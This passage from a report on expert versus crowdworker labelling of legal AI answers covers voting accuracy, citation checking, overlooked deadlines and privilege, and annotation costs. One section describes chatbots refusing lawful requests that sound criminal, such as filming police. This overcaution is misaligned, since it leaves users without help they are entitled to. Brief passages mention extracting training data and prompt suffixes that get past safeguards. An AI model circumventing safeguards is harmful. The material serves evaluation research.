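| 7 | 83.2% |

Tripling the number of lawyers adds 7.5 percentage points, and adding two more lawyers adds another 5. These gains are modest and depend on the assumptions.

The 0.67 is the probability that a lawyer is right, not the rate at which lawyers agree. Two lawyers who are each right 67% of the time would agree on only 56% of yes-or-no questions, either because both are right (0.67²) or because both are wrong (0.33²). Two equally accurate lawyers who agree 66.6% of the time, as the French annotators did, would each be right about 79% of the time. That estimate fits the French annotators poorly, because one of them said yes much more often than the other. A developer should still not put an agreement rate into the voting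 formula.

Lawyers' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since lawyers learn from the same textbooks and cases. If an outdated rule leads all of them to the wrong answer on one question in five, no panel of lawyers, however large, can be right on more than 80% of the questions.

Voting works well against careless mistakes, but it makes labels less accurate when most annotators hold a false belief about the law. Suppose that each crowdworker has only a 40% chance of being right about whether fine print binds a consumer whom the seller deceived. A majority of three would be right 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. A developer that sees five crowdworkers nearly agree might conclude that the label is reliable when they merely share a misconception.

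If the law is unsettled, there is no right answer for the majority to find, so the formula does not apply. Suppose that 60% of housing lawyers think a broken lift makes a flat uninhabitable and 40% don't. A random panel of three, deciding by majority, would say yes 65% of the time. Two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time, only slightly less often than two individual lawyers, who would disagree 48% of the time. A panel of several hundred would almost always say yes, but this would only show which opinion is more common. A court could still adopt the minority's view, and a tenant who had relied on the majority's view would then lose.

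### Settling disputes or keeping the votes

Some researchers ask a third expert to adjudicate when two disagree. If the adjudicator is no better than the others and works independently, this gives the same result as a majority vote among three with fewer judgments, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. Floro and colleagues' third annotator judged only the 339 disputed pairs, so the team needed 2,369 judgments instead of 3,045.

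A more accurate adjudicator improves the labels. If the first two lawyers are each right 67% of the time and a specialist who settles their disputes is right 90% of the time, the final label is right 84.7% of the time, which is better than a majority vote among seven ordinary lawyers. However, the specialist never sees the cases in which the first two made the same mistake.

Adjudication can also hide whose opinion the label reflects. The French adjudicator answered no in 92.6% of disputes and sided with the stricter annotator in 73.5%, close to the 75.5% that answering no every time would have produced. Both figures are what one would expect from someone stricter than either annotator, so they don't show that the stricter annotator was more accurate. Of the 450 pairs finally labeled "yes", the first two annotators had already agreed on 425.

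Korre and colleagues instead kept the votes, labelling a tweet "prosecutable" if all three experts considered it so, "likely prosecutable" if two did, "unlikely prosecutable" if only one did, and "not prosecutable" if none did. Under Greek law, 20 of the 100 tweets are prosecutable by majority vote, but only 4 if the vote must be unanimous and 52 if one expert is enough. A developer that keeps the votes can choose a threshold later. It might remove an answer from training if even one lawyer thinks it could get a tenant evicted, but require a majority before changing an answer's style.

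A developer can also train a classifier on the votes directly. If s is the share of lawyers who flagged an answer and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to a flag, training can reduce this penalty:

penalty = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

When two of three lawyers flag the answer, s is 2/3 and the penalty is smallest at p = 2/3. If the developer had recorded only the majority verdict, s would be 1, and training would push the classifier towards certainty even though the lawyers disagreed.

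There is some evidence that this would be useful. Two-thirds of the false positives from Floro and colleagues' best system were cases on which the annotators had disagreed. The overall score alone doesn't show that the system was much more reliable where the lawyers agreed.

But three votes are a crude measure of uncertainty. On a question that splits the profession 60 to 40, three lawyers will still be unanimous 28% of the time. On a settled question that each lawyer has a 10% chance of getting wrong, they will split 27% of the time. The developer therefore needs to record the lawyers' reasons as well as their votes. The label "likely prosecutable" is slightly misleading, since it describes how many experts said yes, not how likely a prosecutor is to bring charges.

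### Where lawyers differ more from crowdworkers than from each other

None of these studies measured both how much lawyers differ from crowdworkers and how much lawyers differ from each other on the same material, so comparing the two takes some guesswork. Where a clear rule contradicts what most people assume, lawyers probably differ more from crowdworkers than from each other. Fine-print fraud is the best example. New York City's ban on rejecting tenants who use housing vouchers is probably another, because housing lawyers there should know about it and most crowdworkers would have no reason to.

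The same may be true of noticing that an answer ignores an important fact, though the only direct evidence comes from sixteen students. Nobody has shown that lawyers would agree on which missing facts are important, and the human rights experts did not agree much on which of the stated facts were important.

Lawyers disagree much more when they apply a vague standard, as with incitement, or judge overall quality, as with the exam answers. If a developer hires only one lawyer for such a task, another lawyer might well reverse the label. A crowdworker still wouldn't necessarily do as well, because lawyers who disagree about incitement at least know that the offence requires it, whereas a crowdworker might just report whether the tweet offended him.

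Some checks, such as whether an answer asks where the tenant lives, need little legal knowledge. Crowdworkers could presumably do these once a lawyer has decided what to check. But the two experts who applied PRBench's criteria agreed with a kappa of only 0.59, so checking an answer against a list still takes some judgment.

A developer could replace most of this guesswork with a pilot study in which two lawyers and two crowdworkers rate the same few hundred answers. The developer could then compare kappa between the lawyers with kappa between each lawyer and each crowdworker. It should calculate kappa separately for each kind of question, because an average might hide that crowdworkers do well on tone and completeness but regularly approve advice that would cause an English tenant to lose his home.

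## Failures that lawyers notice and others miss

A failure should count as expert-only if both an automatic check and laypeople with time and a search engine would miss it. A crowdworker who approves bad housing advice may just have been in a hurry. If he would have found the mistake with ten more minutes and a search engine, the developer can pay for the extra time instead of hiring a lawyer. If software would have caught it, the developer may need neither the crowdworker nor the lawyer.

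Researchers have tested automatic checks on legal citations, but nobody appears to have measured which legal errors laypeople find when given time and a search engine. The entries for laypeople in this table are therefore educated guesses.

| Failure | Layperson with a search engine | Automatic check | Expert-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Usually finds it | Finds it, if it can search case law | No |
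| Real case cited for something it doesn't hold | Sometimes finds it by reading the judgment | Usually finds it, with many false alarms | Sometimes |
| Overruled authority | Finds it if the change was in the news | Finds it if the answer cites the overruled case | Sometimes |
| Law of the wrong jurisdiction | Finds a wrong country, may miss a wrong court | Largely untested | Sometimes |
| Missing deadline | Finds it only if he suspects there is one | Finds it only if someone has listed the deadline | Usually |
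| Advice that gives up confidentiality or privilege | Finds it only if he suspects a problem | Finds it only if someone has described the problem | Usually |
| Defamatory answer or disclosure of personal data | Notices the output, may not know its legal significance | Much the same | Only the legal label |
| Refusal of a lawful request that sounds criminal | Notices the refusal and can often look up the law | Detects the refusal, may share the mistake | Rarely |

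The test overestimates laypeople, because many don't check at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* covers 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, and most mention no checking, though some people may have checked without saying so. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often start from a mistaken theory of the law and then trust an answer that agrees with it. If so, they may also search for pages that support that theory. A paid annotator has no stake in the dispute and should do better.

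### Invented citations

In *AI and Chambers*, the English barrister Sonaike describes how in 2023 he asked ChatGPT about an employment case and got back a useful-sounding Court of Appeal decision called *Guney*. He could not find it on BAILII, a free database of judgments, on the subscription service Westlaw, or on Google, and the citation belonged to a different case. Anyone could have done the BAILII and Google searches.

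Software can also find errors in legal writing. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 passages from US appellate briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. Models then looked for the errors using web search and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions.

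| Error | Share found by GPT-5 | Share found by Qwen3-8B, a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% | 58% |
| Case name that doesn't match the citation | 100% | 49% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 31% |
| Real case cited for something it doesn't hold | 83% | 46% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 19% |

GPT-5's 100% detection rate for non-existent cases may overstate its ability, because Liu and colleagues made those cases up using series of law reports that don't exist, while chatbots often use real series. But *Guney* had a real citation under the wrong name, and GPT-5 also found every error of that kind.

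Only 41% of the text GPT-5 flagged contained an error. One cause of the false alarms is that free databases are incomplete. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found on CourtListener, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. An American layperson without a Westlaw subscription would have the same difficulty. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly all judgments since 2001, so a failed search there is much better evidence that a case is fake.

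Language models still invent citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of fake or mismatched citations was about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Models released since then may do better. A developer doesn't need lawyers to find most of these errors.

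### Real cases that don't support the claim

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three AI research tools sold to lawyers, along with GPT-4, on 202 legal questions. The three tools retrieve documents before answering, and their vendors had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations or even being free of them. Magesh and colleagues objected that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* for every claim and still be "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case exists.

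Magesh and colleagues checked whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether its sources supported it. An answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is "misgrounded". They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was correct but cited nothing.

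Three people graded the answers, and a fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 of them. The fourth grader reached the same outcome in 85.4% of cases, a kappa of 0.77. Agreement was higher than in most of the figures for lawyers judging incitement or the quality of exam answers, probably because the graders had a narrower question to answer, whether a source supports a claim. The possible outcomes also included refusals, which are easy to agree on.

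Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. The products have changed since, so the examples are more useful than the rates. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that, under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite and said so in one plain sentence, so a layperson who opened the judgment would have had a fair chance of noticing the error.

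Another example is harder to spot. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, the tool wrote that the court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Someone who searched the judgment for the quoted words would find them and might well check no further.

GPT-5 found 83% of the misstated holdings in Liu and colleagues' test, so most of these errors can be caught without a lawyer. Lawyers did not take the same test, so it is unclear whether they would have found the other 17%. But GPT-5 also raised false alarms, and someone has to read the cases to rule them out. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model tested in a different setup, raised far fewer false alarms (76% of its flags were right) but found only 66% of the misstated holdings.

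### Overruled and inapplicable law

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should check whether an authority supports a claim for the relevant place, date and court. A case can be real and accurately described and still fail all of these checks.

Commercial databases mark cases that later courts have overruled, while CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law. Even with the commercial markers, an answer can rely on an overruled rule without being flagged. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion regulation, it cited a case that had not been overturned and carried a positive marker, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without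 citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool was suppressing citations that carried a red flag. A program that checks only the citations would find nothing wrong in either answer.

A layperson would probably catch the mistake about abortion, because the Supreme Court's decision was front-page news. A layperson would be much less likely to know that Missouri's highest court rejected one of the uncited rules in 2004. That rule concerned when a court of equity may also decide ordinary legal claims.

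Models get amended statutes wrong, even though these should be easier to check because a search will often turn up the current text. In a test on Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found high-confidence error rates of 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied the rule from before an amendment, and it rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. An annotator who took confidence as a sign of accuracy would approve many of these answers.

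*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) includes a task in which a model receives the overruling judgment and names the case it overruled. This tests the model's reading, but a chatbot's user doesn't know the later judgment exists and so can't provide it.

Law from the wrong country is often easy to spot. The tenant knows where he lives, and if he searches for "withholding rent" and "England" he will probably find Shelter's advice. It is harder to notice when an answer relies on the wrong court within a country. Lexis+ AI wrote that a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, had not settled what employees must prove when they claim retaliation for taking family or medical leave. It cited three real cases. One was a recent, controlling decision of that court, and the other two were older lower-court rulings that applied a different standard. A reader has to know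 how the courts rank to see that the question was settled. Liu and colleagues did not test for this kind of error, so a good model might catch it if told to look.

Expert labels for such errors can go out of date, just as rubrics can. One claim that Magesh and colleagues reviewed was that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. They labeled it a hallucination because that court had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024.

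Experts also disagree about which rule applies. Floro and colleagues examined 66 cases in which their best system wrongly reported that a French court had applied an article of the Civil Code. In 28 of them, the system had found the right area of law but the wrong rule, such as a general article that a special regime displaces. The two annotators had disagreed on 17 of those 28. A single lawyer's label may therefore be unreliable for the errors that non-lawyers are least likely to notice.

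It isn't clear whether these subtler errors have become rarer since 2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. Liu and colleagues' figures for eight generations of ChatGPT cover only fake and mismatched citations, not these subtler errors.

### Missing deadlines

Suppose the tenant has received court papers. The chatbot explains the warranty of habitability well but never mentions that he has to respond by a certain date. Every sentence is true, and a citation checker would pass them all. The tenant could find the date in a few minutes if he knew to look for it. A model grader could check for it too, but only an expert would notice the omission until a lawyer had added the deadline to the rubric.

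*Parthenon Law* (2026) gives some idea of how common such omissions are. When an AI agent running GPT-5.5 did legal tasks, 16.5% of the criteria it failed involved a missing amount, date, threshold, formula or deadline, with no separate figure for deadlines. Another 23.1% involved missing facts or parties. But software sorted the failures by keyword and checked for numbers and dates first, so a failure that also fitted another class was counted under numbers and dates.

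A model's answer can also be wrong about a deadline. One answer from Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court could not hear a late complaint even if the other side failed to object. Anyone can find out that the paragraph doesn't exist by reading the rule, but it takes more knowledge to work out what the error means for someone who has already missed the date. The Supreme Court had held that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional, so a creditor who believed the answer might give up too soon.

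### What legal experts raised about chatbots' advice

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 20 legal experts how chatbots should respond to laypeople's legal questions. They were 12 attorneys, four law faculty members, three law students and a researcher, and all but two were based in the US. The experts met in seven online workshops in August 2023.

The researchers had collected 33 cases from a Reddit forum for legal advice and from legal practice. Each expert saw 20 of them and picked a few to study. For each, the expert chose among seven kinds of response:

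- a warning that the question may violate the content policy
- a refusal
- a refusal with sympathy
- relevant information without an opinion
- help in working through the question
- help in working through possible outcomes
- a recommended action

The experts then explained their choices to one another. All but one studied only two cases, so the 33 cases received 42 reviews in total.

Cheong and colleagues used the discussions to identify 25 considerations, which concern the user, the question, the AI's abilities and the effects of an answer. (The numbers they give for these four groups add up to 24.) Some take little legal training to notice, such as whether the user could afford to travel. They argue that three had been overlooked in the literature on language models: unauthorised practice of law, confidentiality and liability. Legal scholars had already written about these issues in connection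 with AI.

US states prohibit unlicensed people from giving legal advice, so even a correct answer might count as unauthorised practice. A client can sue a lawyer for negligent advice, but some of the experts thought that chatbot companies could escape liability for wrong answers through disclaimers or immunity laws. What a client tells a lawyer is usually privileged, so an opponent can't demand it in court, whereas a conversation with a chatbot probably has no such protection. An annotator who fact-checked every sentence of an answer would still miss these problems, because none of them is a false statement.

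For example, a chatbot might offer to assess the tenant's chances if he pastes in his solicitor's letter of advice. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales has warned that putting confidential information into tools such as ChatGPT would waive privilege, according to Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026). The tenant could find that warning online, but the offer seems helpful and he has no reason to search for it. A model grader would catch the offer only if someone had told it to look for such requests. Even lawyers may disagree about the risk, since Cheong and colleagues cite research suggesting that privilege may cover conversations with chatbots in some jurisdictions.

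Most of the experts preferred information to verdicts, and few chose to recommend an action. This was partly because the cases left out facts that could change the answer, and partly because the experts doubted whether models could apply the law reliably. The rules on unauthorised practice also distinguish information from advice. For example, saying that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state is information, while saying that a man who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car could be guilty of it is an opinion.

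The experts disagreed about how far a chatbot could go before it crossed that line. Several wanted it to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. One objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them was already a lawyer's job. They also disagreed about whether models could ever tailor advice to a person's circumstances, and some opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions. Experts who used AI more in daily life seemed more open to tailored answers, but with only 20 people this is weak evidence.

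A developer should be careful about training a model on lawyers' preference for information over advice. An English tenant who is about to stop paying rent needs to be told to keep paying, but a lawyer who objects to recommendations on principle might mark that answer down. The distinction between information and advice protects clients from incompetent advisers, but critics say it also prevents people from getting affordable help. Developers should tell annotators whether to apply this distinction.

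The workshops can't show that only experts would have thought of these issues, because no laypeople discussed the same cases. A privacy-conscious crowdworker might well have thought of confidentiality, for instance.

### Lawful requests that sound criminal

*Glik v. Cunniffe*, the appeals decision in PRBench's New Hampshire rubric, recognised a right to film the police in public. A model might still refuse to tell someone in New Hampshire how to film officers arresting a man in a public park, because the request resembles wiretapping or interfering with the police.

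Anyone can see that the model refused, and software can count refusals. A layperson can also quickly look up whether filming the police is legal, so it rarely takes a lawyer to notice that the model refused a lawful request. The exceptions are requests whose lawfulness depends on details, like that of the man asleep in his car. A model grader is less reliable than a search because it may make the same association that led to the refusal.

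There is little evidence on how well lawyers judge refusals. None of Cheong and colleagues' experts chose the content warning for any case, which suggests they saw nothing improper in laypeople asking about their legal problems. Laypeople might not have chosen the warning either. The experts didn't want chatbots to help people evade the police, so they would presumably approve of some refusals. An expert who opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions might approve of nearly all refusals.

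### Objectionable and actionable output

In *Fit for Deployment?*, Effoduh, a law professor in Canada, argues that lawyers can distinguish merely objectionable output from output that someone could sue over. In 2023, he took part in a red-teaming exercise with engineers, ethicists and security researchers. He recalls that while his colleagues looked mostly for violent or biased content, he was thinking about legal claims.

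He gives two examples. When the model made false statements about a living person, he considered what a claimant would have to prove for defamation and how this varies between countries. When the team extracted what looked like fragments of training data, he asked whether this breached data protection law, including the EU right to have personal data erased. Without a lawyer, he writes, the team might have recorded both simply as "problematic outputs".

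If so, the others would still have noticed them. Effoduh contributed by identifying the legal claim, which could affect how urgently a developer responds. By this section's test, noticing the outputs doesn't require legal expertise, though recognizing their legal significance may. A layperson can look up whether a named landlord has a fraud conviction, and software can flag every accusation against a named person, but probably neither could determine whether the landlord would win a lawsuit. Lawyers may not know either because, as Effoduh mentions, it is hard to establish fault when the "speaker" is an algorithm.

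His essay is an account by one participant who wants more lawyers to do this work, and it has no comparison group. He doesn't report how many outputs he flagged that his colleagues had missed, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. The essay is good evidence that a lawyer asks different questions, but not that the answers made the model safer.

### What lawyers miss

Lawyers also miss errors that anyone could find. Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers* describes a 2026 insolvency case in which an English judge asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. The firm replied with what looked like a quotation from the insolvency rules. The judge looked up the rule and found no such power. A junior lawyer had used AI to research the answer, and the firm had sent it to the court without looking up the rule.

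Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech’s Fault?* describes a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations that included nearly 600 instances involving lawyers by June 2026. Most of the errors in the database came from people representing themselves. It includes only errors that a court or tribunal identified, so it can't show how often lawyers miss them. But a developer shouldn't assume that a lawyer has looked up a citation just because she approved the answer.

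GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes in old appellate briefs that lawyers had written without AI and that Liu and colleagues had assumed were correct. One brief misquoted "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad".

Experience with fake citations may make people more careful. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, Indian law students who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. However, students who check more will find more fabrications, so the careful checking may have come first.

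Lawyers can also miss technical attacks. Magesh and colleagues mention research showing that adding certain strings of text to the end of a prompt could get past a model's safeguards. Legal training would not lead someone to try this. Effoduh, who is not a computer scientist, says he had as much to learn from his technical colleagues as he had to offer them. A team of only lawyers would probably never have extracted the training data whose legal status interested him.

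Some harmful answers break no law. A chatbot could accurately explain a harassment victim's rights and then encourage her to confront the harasser alone. The advice is dangerous, but she might have no legal claim over it. Lawyers can notice this sort of harm. Cheong and colleagues' experts raised emotional effects and the danger of making things worse for victims, but they had been asked which response was appropriate. A lawyer asked to rate only legal liability, as in DLA Piper's method, could give the chatbot's answer the lowest risk score.

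## What lawyers' judgments cost and how many can be bought

Lawyers' mistakes would matter less if a developer could cheaply have several lawyers judge every answer. Whether a developer can do this depends on how much lawyers are paid, how long each judgment takes and how many suitable lawyers want the work. Developers often hire lawyers through expert-data vendors, companies that recruit professionals and sell their judgments. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, is one of the biggest, and much of the public information about lawyers' pay comes from its advertisements.

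### Advertised pay

Mercor offers lawyers $55 to $150 or more an hour, according to its undated recruitment page *Explore open AI roles for lawyers*. It offers $100 to $150 to specialists in corporate law, regulation or intellectual property, and $55 to $135 to lawyers on general projects.

Employment lawyers with one to four years' experience can also earn $100 to $150 in Mercor's *Legal Expert* job, listed in about May 2026. Mercor's 2025 listing *Lawyers (T14)* offered the same rate only to graduates of top US law schools with at least two years' experience. Mercor may have become less selective for the same money, though two listings for different projects can't establish a trend.

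Some offers are much higher. PYMNTS cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, published in October 2026, cautions that such listings don't show how common the work is or how many paid hours a contractor can get.

*Civil Rights Attorney*, a Mercor listing on Legal.io, offers $1,750 to $2,150 per task, although its heading wrongly suggests about $2,000 an hour. Each task is to build a realistic copy of a public-interest lawyer's digital workspace and design work for an AI agent to do in it. At $400 an hour, the fee would pay for about five hours. There is no evidence that this is the listing Bloomberg saw.

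Lawyers elsewhere may earn less. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article about Mercor in Dagens PS, reports that an Italian lawyer told Fast Company his legal assignments start at around $80 an hour. The same article, the careers site Built In and CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* give rates for people without professional training.

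| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist legal work at Mercor | $100–150 | Mercor |
| General legal projects at Mercor | $55–135 | Mercor |
| Expert work, including law, at DataAnnotation | from $40 | Built In |
| Generalist work at Mercor | $50 | CBS News |
| Average for AI trainers | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Generalist work at DataAnnotation | from $20 | Built In |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
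| Generalist work at Outlier, owned by Scale AI | up to $15 | Built In |

Mercor compiled the $31 average from salary websites, so it is a competitor's estimate of what the rest of the industry pays. How much more lawyers cost depends heavily on which generalists they are compared with. A specialist at $125 an hour costs two and a half times as much as one of Mercor's generalists, but about six times as much as a generalist at DataAnnotation's starting rate.

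### What the developer pays

A vendor charges the developer more than it pays the lawyer. Handshake, a graduate job site that now also sells training data, estimates that 60% to 70% of its clients' spending goes to contractors, according to Sacra's *Handshake's move to own labeling infrastructure*. At that share, the developer would pay between $179 and $208 for an hour of work that earns the lawyer $125.

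Mercor's own figures suggest that contractors receive a similar share, about 73% of what clients spend. The company says it pays out $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, and Dagens PS reports that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. The estimate is rough, because the two figures may not refer to the same month and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

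A single answer can be expensive even at ordinary hourly rates. The Information describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering difficult questions. Each question took about two hours, so the experts' pay alone came to around $200 per answer. OpenAI used the answers, and it has sought such questions in law as well as in medicine and science. Choosing between two finished answers takes much less time.

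### From an hourly rate to a cost per judgment

*JudgmentBench* gives the times needed for a cost calculation and two hourly rates for lawyers, $125 and $1,000. The lower rate happens to be the midpoint of Mercor's range for specialists. The higher rate, used for the law-firm volunteers, is presumably closer to what a client would pay the firm than to what the lawyer earns.

| Task | Median time | Cost at $125 an hour | Cost at $1,000 an hour |
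|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 1.92 minutes | $4.00 | $32.00 |
| Scoring one answer with a rubric | 4.73 minutes | $9.85 | $78.83 |

A budget based on these medians would be too low, because the bill depends on the total time, and a few slow judgments add a lot to that total without moving the median. If every judgment in *JudgmentBench* had taken the median time for its method, the lawyers would have needed about 170 hours. They spent 242 hours, 42% more.

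The 242 hours exclude 56 judgments with recorded times of over half an hour. The longest was recorded at 54 hours, evidently because somebody had left the task open, but others may have been real work. If each of the 56 had taken 30 minutes, the total would rise by 28 hours.

The study's imputed value of $48,500 works out to about $15.80 for each of its 3,069 judgments. That average combines both methods and both hourly rates. If everyone's time were valued at $125 an hour, it would be about $10.

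Commercial work may also take longer per judgment. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* saved reading time by seeing the same answers more than once, but a developer that wants preferences on 10,000 different prompts can't save time this way. The developer may also want reasons. The work in one hackajob listing for employment lawyers includes comparing two answers and then writing feedback for the researchers. Long work products cost far more to judge. The comparisons in GDPval took over an hour on average, so a single preference would cost more than $125.

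### The price of 10,000 preferences

At the median time and $125 an hour, 10,000 preferences would cost $40,000. The table below gives a more realistic estimate. It uses 2.7 minutes per judgment, 42% more than the median, which assumes that slow judgments were as common for preferences as in the study as a whole. The numbers for repeat labels, review and training are also assumptions.

| Item | Hours | Pay at $125 an hour |
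|---|---|---|
| One lawyer's choice on each pair | 450 | $56,250 |
| Choices by two more lawyers on each pair | 900 | $112,500 |
| Review of 10% of the choices | 135 | $16,875 |
| Five hours' training for each of 25 lawyers | 125 | $15,625 |
| **Total** | **1,610** | **$201,250** |

If 60% to 70% of the developer's payment reached the lawyers, the vendor would charge between about $290,000 and $335,000, or $29 to $34 per pair. That is seven to eight times the simple estimate. The vendor's share has to cover recruitment. Mercor pays up to $600 for a successful referral, so finding all 25 lawyers that way could cost $15,000.

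Repeat labels are the largest expense, and a developer may not need them for everything. A majority vote of three lawyers is only moderately more accurate than one lawyer's judgment. For training a reward model, 30,000 pairs each judged by one lawyer might be a better use of the money, since occasional mistakes partly average out. Repeats are easier to justify in a test, where a wrong label counts against a model that gave the right answer.

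If they worked at the same speed, generalists at $20 an hour would make one choice on each pair for $9,000, compared with $56,250 for the lawyers. The saving is attractive when the task is judging tone or completeness. But on legal points that most laypeople get wrong, such as whether fine print excuses a seller's lie, the generalists' labels could make the model worse.

A large AI company can afford even $335,000. Mercor's clients spend that much about every hour and a half, at a rate of $2 billion a year. But labeling a million pairs with the same care would cost about $30 million, and a popular chatbot could produce that many legal answers without a lawyer reading any of them.

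### What CUAD and MAUD were worth

Two older datasets seem far more expensive, mainly because their creators valued the work at law-firm rates. CUAD, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, marks important clauses in 510 commercial contracts. The researchers valued it at over $2 million, assuming that annotators had reviewed each of its 9,283 pages at least four times, at 5 to 10 minutes a page and $500 an hour. That makes 3,100 to 6,200 hours of work, worth $1.5 million to $3.1 million. At $2 million, the dataset's roughly 13,000 annotations cost about $150 each.

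MAUD followed in 2023 and covers merger agreements. It estimates the value of its roughly 47,000 annotations at over $5 million, or about $106 each, again at a rate of around $500 an hour.

Law students did much of the labelling for both datasets, so these estimates aren't what anyone paid. At $125 an hour, the cost per annotation falls to about $38 for CUAD and $27 for MAUD. Both figures are still higher than the cost of a preference in *JudgmentBench*, but the annotators had to find the relevant clauses in long contracts before they could label them.

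### How many lawyers are available

Published figures for Mercor's size vary widely. Mercor claims more than 5 million "domain experts" on its website. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that the network has over 100,000 people, according to Dagens PS. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports 30,000 paid contractors. These figures probably cover different groups, such as people who have registered, people the company has approved and people who are currently working. None of them shows how many are lawyers.

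Payouts are a better guide to how much work is done, though these are also the vendor's own figures. Mercor was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes another Bloomberg report, and $4 million a day by August 2026. At the company's reported average of $111 an hour, $4 million buys about 36,000 hours a day across all professions. If lawyers did 1% of this work, they could finish the 1,610 hours in the table in less than five days. Competitors add to the supply. Handshake's gross revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information.

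Foody says that demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, since unmet demand appeals to investors. But Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, so any shortage is of people who pass its screening, which begins with an interview by an AI avatar, rather than of people who want the work. In one project that bianet describes, the number of workers tripled and they had to compete for tasks. The contractor in that example was a communications specialist, so legal projects may differ.

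The main shortage in law is probably of particular kinds of lawyer. Mercor requires a US licence for its employment-law job but doesn't specify a state.

Suppose a developer spreads its 10,000 preferences evenly over 50 states and 10 fields of law and wants three suitable lawyers for each combination. That makes 500 combinations with 20 pairs each. If no lawyer covered more than one combination, the developer would need 1,500 lawyers, and each would do 54 minutes of labelling after five hours of training. The training would cost about $940,000 and the labelling only $169,000. Many lawyers could cover several fields, and the developer could shorten the training. But hiring narrow specialists is expensive even at a modest hourly rate, because each new one has to be trained before judging anything.

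Other countries and languages multiply the problem, and pay differs greatly between them. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada of Yale University, who found that Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for US doctors, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These rates are for different jobs, so they don't show what a Filipino lawyer would earn, but they suggest that a vendor used to paying $7.50 an hour for work in a language may struggle to attract lawyers who speak it.

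### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Client confidentiality restricts what a lawyer can put into her annotations. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which US states base their own rules, generally forbid her to reveal information relating to a case without the client's consent. She may discuss a hypothetical version of the case if nobody is reasonably likely to work out who the client is.

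Mercor tells applicants for its employment-law job that they won't have access to confidential information from any client or employer, but it also asks them to design realistic scenarios "drawn from your practice". For the civil rights job, it asks for a workspace modelled on the folders a lawyer uses every day, including intake notes and case summaries. A housing lawyer who changed her client's name and address could still leave in enough about the landlord, the broken lift and the hearing date for a neighbour to recognise the case.

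Inventing the whole file is safer. El HuffPost's *Jueces jubilados y abogados cobran hasta 200 dólares la hora*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, describes an exercise in which the model had to find the copyright and trademark problems planted in screenshots, logos and licence agreements for an imaginary video game.

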